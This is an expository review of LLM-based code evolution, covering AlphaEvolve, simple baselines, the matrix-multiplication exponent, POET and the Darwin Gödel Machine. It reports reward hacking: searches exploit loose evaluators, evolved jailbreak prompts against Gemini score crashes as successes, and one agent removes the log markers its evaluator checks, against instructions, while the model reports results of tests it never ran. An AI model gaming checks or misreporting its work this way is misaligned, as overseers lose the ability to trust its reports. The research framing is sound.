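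One group of problems uses a grid where each coordinate has p possible values, p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. When p is 5, the set has 53 of the grid's 125 points. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms but didn't specify the smaller terms after them. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check.

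A related problem is to find the smallest Nikodym set. Every point of the grid must have a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point. In a two-dimensional grid with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. Georgiev and colleagues then said in the prompt that the better result was possible, but not how to get it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q^1.5, and eventually matched the known result.

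Experts helped even more when they suggested a method. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. In three dimensions, its first Nikodym sets used surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand, added a probabilistic argument and got a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the best in the literature.

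Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months of significant effort finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, since a first attempt at one problem takes much less time than learning which questions and scores work.

The searches also exploited loose evaluators, as earlier evolutionary searches had. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. A program can then score well with a function that dips below zero between those points. Some evaluators used cheap language models, and AlphaEvolve exploited their mistakes too.

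More capable models weren't always better value. On one simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. It needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more. But the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's different suggestions kept the population varied.

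### Gains that last and gains that shrink

A careful check can settle whether a mathematical construction is valid, but a program for a practical task may do well on the cases in the evaluator and badly on others.

Google's data centres provide an example where the gain lasted. Each computing job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what is left of the other. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the machine. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

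−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine where the job takes 20% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −2.4, while one where it takes 10% and 40% scores −4.75. The rule therefore favours machines that the job would use evenly. It beat the existing rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

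The gain was less clear in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design activation probes. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values, and here they had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model read every request.

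The search started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the words in a request. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and scored them on validation data, separate from the training data. The researchers measured the chosen designs on a third set that the search had not used. The table shows the main results. The overall error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

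| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting point) | 3.53% | 87.88% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 2.87% | 7.79% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 4.76% |
| Best hand-designed probe | 2.50% | 1.73% |

All four were trained only on short prompts. In a long prompt, averaging can hide a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The hand-designed probe instead takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt, and AlphaEvolve produced designs that do much the same. The difference between the best human and evolved designs was not statistically significant.

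The evolved probe clearly beat its starting point, but Kramár and colleagues found that it improved less on the test data than the search scores had suggested. They think a large early gain came partly from lucky random starts in training, as luck had also inflated the scores of McAndrews's pipelines. They reduced the problem by training each design several times.

The prompt also affected the programs. One version asked the model for a wild idea and told it to "Make it crazy with a capital C". Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators" that were hard to understand.

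In a related search, AlphaEvolve evolved prompts meant to get past Gemini's safeguards. Some grew so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing replies as successes. Kramár and colleagues changed the score to count them as failures. They recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search does not optimise, to fix such problems before paying for a long run.

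### The tool in late 2026

Code evolution is now a commercial product. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and announced its release to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Users still mark the blocks of code that may change. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, they can also choose the models and add background material. This material should preferably stay under 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), because more makes the mutations worse.

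Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists several uses for the system in science outside mathematics. It improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Google now uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. A year earlier, in June 2025, Davis saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics.

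People outside Google can do similar work with open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used another version, OpenEvolve, on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to fit in as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. For an 11×21 grid, they found an arrangement with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that 117 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. They settled two more grid sizes the same way. Each size cost $15 to $30.

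Bhan and colleagues made many of the important choices themselves. They described the problem as a grid rather than a graph, its usual form, because language models handle graphs less well. Each program produced two grids, one that had to obey the rule and one that could break it and still earn partial credit. They also told the model not to rely on pure random search. Even so, the method reproduced the known answer for only four of the seven solved cases they tried.

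### New discoveries or recombined reading?

Bhan and colleagues know of no earlier examples for the grid sizes they settled, so the model probably had nothing to copy. The programs that built the grids were less original. Some shifted a repeating pattern from row to row, some removed a few ones and put others back, and two did little more than print a finished grid. AlphaEvolve's matrix search also used familiar techniques, though in an unusual combination. It reached its final form after 15 mutations, which added AdamW, random noise and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values.

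Georgiev and colleagues reached much the same view. They found that AlphaEvolve was very good at discovering constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had had time to find. They thought in 2025 that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

It is often impossible to tell from the finished program whether the language model remembered an idea or worked it out. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set matched a published one almost everywhere after simple changes of variable. Georgiev and colleagues had not given it the paper containing that set, but the paper may have been in the language model's training data. The same doubt applies to the evolved probes, because their technique of taking the highest score over parts of a text has been standard since at least 2011.

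The experiment that gave the model the same starting program every time is some evidence against simple recall. If the model had memorised the best answers, it should not have needed to build on its earlier attempts. But it could still have memorised the individual techniques, and selection could then have found a combination that worked.

A cleaner test would be to train a language model only on text written before a technique was known, then see whether evolution with that model still finds the technique. Researchers with access to the training data could also search it for each edit in a successful program's ancestry, and 15 mutations are few enough to check one by one. Problems in a newly invented formal system would help too, since their solutions could not be in the training data, though the model could still apply general programming methods.

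A familiar technique in the result would not prove that the language model reproduced it from its training data. AutoML-Zero used no training text and still mostly rediscovered known techniques.

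## Does a wider search space matter more than a better search?

AlphaEvolve combines its language model with many other components, including a database of earlier programs and rules for choosing parents. Novikov and colleagues showed that it did worse when it could not build on its earlier programs, but they did not compare it with a much simpler system on the same budget. Other researchers have since made such comparisons with similar systems, and the simple methods often did about as well. Changing what a search could express sometimes helped far more than changing the search method.

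### Sampling without selection

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple methods. The first sends a language model the same request many times and keeps the best program. This is random search with a language model supplying the candidates, like the random sampling that did well in some spaces of neural network layouts.

The second method works in rounds of 20 programs. For each new program, it shows the model three programs picked at random from those in the previous round that ran without errors, so a high score doesn't make a program more likely to be picked. After ten rounds, it starts again from scratch.

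Their main baseline was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. The table also shows AlphaEvolve's results, although its budget was unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
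| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distances between 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
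| Triangles among 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Against ShinkaEvolve on nine problems, independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five, so "competitive" is a generous description. The method with rounds won four, tied two and lost three, so the description is reasonable for it. AlphaEvolve beat all three methods on five problems.

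Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. The method with rounds did at least as well as AIDE, a specialized system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, and independent sampling did so in two.

### Changing the problem

Every method in the table has the same score on the uncertainty inequality. This problem concerns a symmetric function that is zero or negative at its centre. Beyond some distance from the centre, the function never drops below zero. Its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, has a distance of the same kind. The aim is to find a function that makes the product of the two distances as small as possible.

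Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a weighted sum of four fixed curves. One condition ties the weights together, which leaves three numbers to choose. AlphaEvolve used the same formulation, and so did Gideoni and colleagues at first. The language model could write any program, but the program had to return three numbers. All the methods stopped at 0.3521, which is probably close to the best that three numbers allow.

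Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand. They allowed eight curves instead of four and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had. Even a better search of the old space could not have found the new function, because that space did not contain it.

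They also narrowed the search space for three other problems. When no circle in the packing could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. When the functions for the other two problems could have only ten steps, the methods again scored the same or nearly the same, and their scores were worse than without the limit.

Widening a search space can never make its best design worse, so part of this result is true by definition. The more useful finding is that quite different searches all reached the same limit, so a better search would have gained nothing. The spheres in 11 dimensions did leave room for improvement. A program could return any arrangement, including AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, but the three cheap methods found at most 438. To find more, they needed a better search, more money or better hints. Widening the space can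 also make the calculations unstable, as happened when Gideoni and colleagues tried to go beyond eight curves.

### Hints and lucky scores

A search can also look better because of its prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles states the best known score, suggests where to put large and small circles, and recommends software for adjusting their radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that did little more than describe the problem.

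Six runs are weak evidence, because even if the prompt made no difference, four successes would fall in this pattern one time in five. The hints also seem to suit one particular system, because both simple methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one.

Noise caused a different problem when Gideoni and colleagues searched for agent scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. Each candidate scaffold answered the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, three times, and the search kept the one with the best score. On the 2025 questions, the selected scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, whether they came from ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS or independent sampling.

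All of them did worse than a majority vote, which asks the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting's accuracy fell by only about 5%, so harder questions probably explain only part of the larger drop. The searches had also picked scaffolds that got lucky on 90 answers, as McAndrews's search did with its pipelines. After ten tests of each scaffold, ShinkaEvolve's winner and the one from independent sampling scored almost the same. Gideoni and colleagues then retested the best fifth of the sampled scaffolds and chose a new winner, which beat all the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

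### Does the search procedure matter after all?

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because testing all the methods cost more than $70 per problem. Single runs can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, the system with the worst average result did best when the researchers compared each system's best run out of 40.

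The budgets were also small. Gideoni and colleagues think their results would hold with much larger ones, and cite later work in which a very simple system rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. That work supports their view in one field, but it does not show what a simple method would need to reach 593 spheres.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, made a more careful comparison on 40 programming-contest problems. They gave every method they ran the same budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars, and counted all its language-model calls toward it. They ran each method three times and recorded their predictions in advance. One method, refinement, has the model revise a program using its test results and start over after six versions.

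| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (adapted) | 27 | 1,402 |
| Refinement | 54 | 1,560 |

Independent sampling again did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, but refinement beat both. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so the same money paid for fewer tests. This explains only part of the gap, because even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below a similar refinement method.

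Refinement is similar to the oldest evolutionary algorithm. Like Rechenberg and Schwefel's method in 1964, it changes one design and goes back if the change doesn't help. But the language model can also use information about which tests failed, as Turing's experimenter would. The choice of search therefore mattered here, even though every method could write the same programs. It mattered less on two other sets of problems, where the similar refinement method beat independent sampling by a margin small enough to be chance.

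Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), one ShinkaEvolve run of 200 programs did 1.15 times as well as 200 independent samples on one task. Two evolutionary runs with 200 programs between them did worse than independent sampling, so luck may have played a large part.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, examined the parts of a system that made a language model work in a loop, where it stated a hypothesis, predicted a test's result, ran the test and explained any difference. The system had written a program that beat a standard tool at finding patterns in DNA. In a later experiment, seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model and prompt. The full system did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model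 only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith concludes that such systems only sample and recombine what the model learned in training, but results from one problem are weak evidence for such a general claim.

Even a record-breaking result may depend little on the search loop that produced it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes about 400 lines of code that keep a single program, with no evolutionary database, and replace it whenever the language model writes a better one. The code ran overnight on a home computer and broke ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of different sizes into a square, at a cost of $27.72.

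The starting program beat all ten records before the loop made any changes. The later rounds raised the combined score by only about 1%, so at least three-quarters of the margin over the old records came from the starting program. The loop set no record for 26 circles, a case that AlphaEvolve and many other systems had already tried. The old records for larger numbers of circles were probably easier to beat because fewer people had worked on them.

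### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A much larger change of method took place in 2026 in the study of matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven. Mathematicians use ω (omega) for the lowest exponent that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

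The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and every method has to produce them all. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

For 40 years, every improvement to the matrix multiplication exponent relied on Strassen's laser method, according to Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The method starts with a different calculation that is known to need few operations, and considers many copies of it together. Setting some variables to zero leaves a collection of separate matrix multiplications. If there are enough of them, matrix multiplication must also need few operations.

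Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found an especially good starting calculation, which gave a bound of 2.376 on ω in 1990. By 2025, later researchers had lowered the bound to 2.371339 by analysing the same calculation more cleverly. The latest version of the analysis turns the task into an optimization problem. Any set of numbers that satisfies the constraints proves a bound on ω, and better numbers prove a smaller one.

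In August 2026, Dupont and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.371177 in two steps. They first rewrote the optimization problem so that graphics processors could solve it by gradient descent. This let them divide the starting calculation at one more level than before, which raised the number of adjustable values from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. The rewriting and gradient descent lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

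Dupont and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimizer. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best solution its parent had found. This lowered the bound by another 0.000065. About 60% of the total gain therefore came from the reformulation with gradient descent, and about 40% from AlphaEvolve. They wrote that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas.

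### A different starting point

The new ideas came within weeks. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reports that OpenAI brought the bound below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. Both results were for complex numbers and came from multiplying polynomials.

A polynomial is an expression such as 3 + 2t + 5t², with coefficients 3, 2 and 5. The direct way to multiply two polynomials with ten coefficients each uses 100 multiplications, one for each pair of coefficients. But 19 are enough, because the product has only 19 coefficients, so its values at 19 points determine it, and each value takes one multiplication. Polynomial multiplication therefore needs few multiplications, so it is the kind of calculation that can serve as a starting point.

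*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how the OpenAI proof gets from polynomials to matrices. Multiplying a polynomial by a single number multiplies each coefficient by that number, which is also the simplest case of matrix multiplication. The proof breaks large polynomial products into smaller ones until only such cases remain, then combines them into large square matrices.

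One step of the proof computes three smaller products from a single product of a polynomial f with a much longer polynomial. It uses the lowest coefficients of the longer polynomial for one product and the highest for another. It fits the third between them by partly exchanging the roles of input and output.

Amanov and colleagues extended the bound from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) reaches the same bound with a variant of a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990. That suggests the improvement came from the new way of handling polynomials rather than from a more advanced way of deriving a bound from it.

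On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With a faster method, one could repeatedly compress certain networks until they were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI also produced a computer-checked version of the proof for methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication.

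| Date | Bound on ω | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's method |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Laser method, gradient descent and AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | Polynomial multiplication |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | Polynomial multiplication |
| November 2026 | exactly 2.25 | Proof that nothing lower is possible |

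After August, the bound still had 0.121177 to fall. That is about 750 times the August gain of 0.000162.

### Could the older method have got there?

Mathematicians had already proved limits on the laser method, but each theorem covers only certain versions of it. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014) proved limits for two. The standard version of the time, which analysed more and more copies of the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation step by step, cannot give a bound below 2.3725. Their own extension, the laser method with merging, can combine some of the pieces into larger matrix multiplications, but it cannot give a bound below 2.3078 when applied to the same calculation and its close relatives.

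*Further limitations of the known approaches for matrix multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2017) covers a different family of starting calculations. Its limit holds for any way of extracting matrix multiplications by monomial degeneration, which multiplies the variables by powers of a very small quantity and keeps only the dominant terms. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) shows that a still more general way of analysing the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation cannot give a bound below 2.16805.

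The August bound is below 2.3725, so the first theorem cannot cover the analysis behind it. If that analysis counts as a form of merging, the limit of 2.3078 would keep it from reaching 9/4 (2.25). The 2014 theorem could not directly settle whether it counts, because the analysis dates from 2023. Alman's limit of 2.16805 is lower than 9/4, so it does not rule out reaching 9/4 from the old starting point. The optimization problem was also a practical obstacle, because its size grows doubly exponentially with the number of levels.

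Alman and Vassilevska Williams also co-wrote the August paper. They knew the limits of the laser method as well as anyone, but still chose to work within it to improve the bounds.

### An unfair race

The events of 2026 are not a controlled comparison between AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's model. Dupont and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to improve an optimizer, not to find a new method. It could rewrite the optimizer in any way, but the evaluator accepted only solutions to one optimization problem from the laser method, so AlphaEvolve could not have submitted the polynomial route even if one of its programs had found it. The OpenAI model had to prove a bound on ω and could use any method. The two systems also used different language models and different amounts of computation.

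This case shows how much a choice made before the run can limit the result. Even a perfect optimizer could only have found the best bound available at the chosen level of the laser method. The case does not show that evolutionary search would have failed if given a wider task.

A fair test would give both systems the same open question, the same language model and the same budget, and accept any valid proof. AlphaEvolve would also need a score that rewarded partial progress, which would be hard to write. For example, fitting a third polynomial product into the space between two others lowers the bound on ω only in combination with the proof's other steps, so a search that scored each idea by the bound it gave would probably have discarded it.

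## Can a system evolve its own encoding, objective and search method?

NASA's engineers had to rewrite the antenna's encoding when the orbit changed. The bound on matrix multiplication fell sharply only after OpenAI's model used an approach that AlphaEvolve's evaluator could not have accepted. A system that could change its own encoding, objective or search method might not need people to make such changes. Researchers have evolved several of these parts, usually one or two at a time, and the parts they left fixed have then tended to limit the search.

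### Kinds of novelty

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor builds on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others to distinguish three kinds of novelty. Which kind a novelty belongs to depends on how people described the system when it started. Taylor's examples come from programs that evolve virtual creatures.

| Novelty | Relation to the original description | Example |
|---|---|---|
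| Exploratory | Fits it, with new values or combinations | A limb length that no earlier creature had |
| Expansive | Needs a new description, built from the same general concepts | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | Needs a new concept | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

The table classifies creatures by what they do rather than by how their genotypes encode it, so a system with a fixed encoding can still produce transformational novelty. Taylor thinks this can happen when the parts of a design have effects in more than one domain. The evolved radio seems to be an example, because the board's metal tracks could pick up radio waves as well as carry current.

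Taylor also counts endless exploratory novelty as a kind of open-endedness. A fixed search space is finite, but it can hold more useful designs than evolution could visit in the lifetime of the universe.

### Novel and learnable

A single surprise doesn't make a system open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The observer studies the first t products and then predicts a later one, number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the average error of that prediction, the products are

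- novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
- learnable if ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an observer who has studied ten aircraft designs predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 40th with an error of 9. The later design is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If studying five more designs cuts the error on the 20th from 5 to 3, the observer is also learning from the designs. Later designs must keep getting harder to predict, and studying more designs must keep improving the predictions.

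A television showing random static fails the test for novelty because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, each change may be new, but the output is not learnable because the old patterns don't help the observer predict the next one.

The answer depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from a series of aircraft designs, and an alien expert might find nothing new in them. The observer also chooses which features to predict, and the definition uses that choice to represent what is interesting. So it still requires the kind of judgment that novelty search did, where someone had to decide which behaviours counted as different.

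No experiment can check everything a system will ever produce, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in simulated worlds with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

### Mutation sizes

Mutation size is the oldest example of a setting that an evolutionary algorithm changes for itself. Suppose a design consists of ten numbers, its score rises as it gets closer to the best design, and it is now one unit away. Mutation adds a random amount to each number. If those amounts have a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of the mutants are improvements. If the standard deviation is 1, only about one in 9,000 is, because nearly all of them overshoot. But a search that starts 100 units away would progress very slowly with a standard deviation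 of 0.1.

Self-adaptive evolution strategies store the step size σ in the genotype and mutate it before they mutate the design:

1. Change the step size: σ′ = σ × e^(τz), where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution.
2. Change each number in the design: xᵢ′ = xᵢ + σ′zᵢ, with a fresh random number for each.
3. Score the new design, and let it pass on σ′ if it survives.

A common choice for τ is 1/√n, where n is the number of values in the design. With ten values, a typical mutation multiplies or divides the step size by about 1.4.

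The algorithm doesn't score the step size σ directly. A step size survives because it has just produced a good design, so steps tend to shrink as the search nears an optimum. If parents are kept, a lucky design with a bad step size can stay in the population and keep producing poor offspring. This is one argument for "comma" selection, which discards all the parents.

Selection favors step sizes that help immediately, so near a minor peak the steps shrink and the search becomes even less likely to jump to a higher one. Better tuning doesn't fully fix this. People also still set the rule for changing σ, the encoding, the objective and the population size.

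### Tasks

In the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, the tasks evolve too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to evolve obstacle courses together with neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged walker across them. A run starts with an easy course and an untrained network, and then repeats three steps:

1. Mutate courses whose walkers are doing well. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and add the most unusual of the rest.
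2. Improve each walker on its own course with a kind of evolution strategy.
3. Try walkers on each other's courses, and replace any walker that a newcomer beats.

The third step lets a walker learn a skill on one course and use it on another, much as MAP-Elites lets a slow, heavy robot have fast, light descendants.

POET's encoding described a course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground. Mutation could make a stump taller but could not produce a new kind of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small network of mathematical functions, like those that generate Picbreeder's pictures. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT can keep adding to the network, so in theory the encoding can describe any landscape.

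The new encoding also needed a new way to tell whether two courses were different. With the old encoding, the program could compare stump heights, but two networks with different formulas may produce much the same ground. Enhanced POET compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that moves with a leg raised may come last on flat ground and first among tall stumps, so those two courses pose different problems. This measure doesn't refer to stumps or legs, so it could work for other kinds of task.

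Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the system later solved. POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, as POET ran out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. Enhanced POET's count rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to solve, but it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds.

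The researchers changed the algorithm and the encoding together, but the encoding probably caused most of the difference in results. When they used the new way of comparing courses with the old encoding, they got the same variety and difficulty as before but used 82% more computation.

The researchers also took 15 courses that Enhanced POET had solved and tried to solve each one separately with the same amount of computation. One method trained a walker directly on the course. The other started with flat ground and raised it towards its final shape in steps of 2%. Both could solve courses from early in the runs but did much worse on later ones. The test favours POET because the researchers chose only courses it had solved, but it shows that POET's indirect route found skills that the direct methods missed.

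Even so, they expect Enhanced POET to run out of new challenges eventually. Its richer encoding raised the first limit, since it can describe any landscape. But the walker has one fixed body that can cross only some of them, so the body will probably be the next limit.

### The system's own code

Self-modifying programs are an old idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. He later proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement.

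Such proofs are out of reach for most practical changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with a program that gives the model instructions and tools, and the agent can edit the program but not the model. A run repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
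2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose one improvement.
3. Have it write that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the copy to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks the researchers used, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

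The agents gave themselves a tool that replaces a chosen passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, as the original tool did. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. Any programmer would recognise these ideas, but the system found a useful combination of them without anyone choosing them.

Some of the improvements transferred to other benchmarks and language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the original with either of two other models.

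Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points, and the version in which the original agent wrote every change still gained 19. Most of the gain didn't require agents to become better at improving agents, and the archive mattered more. The winner's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents, rather like the step before EQU in Avida. A system that kept only the best agent would have lost them.

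### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, the system gamed its score. The language model sometimes reported the results of tests it had not run. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented this, so they made the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it used a tool. The evaluator detected invented tool use by looking for these markers in the model's own text.

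One agent earned 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem of invented results. Another earned a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it did so by removing the code that wrote the markers the evaluator checked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator found no sign of it.

The researchers hid the evaluator's checking code from the agents, which gamed the evaluation more often when they could see it. But the evaluator relied on a log that the agents' own code produced. Preventing a system from editing its evaluator isn't enough if the system can still edit the data the evaluator uses.

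### The improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written prompt to turn test logs into a proposal for the next change. It also assumes that agents that get better at programming tasks also get better at reprogramming themselves. This assumption is plausible for code, but an agent that evolved to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing software.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code.

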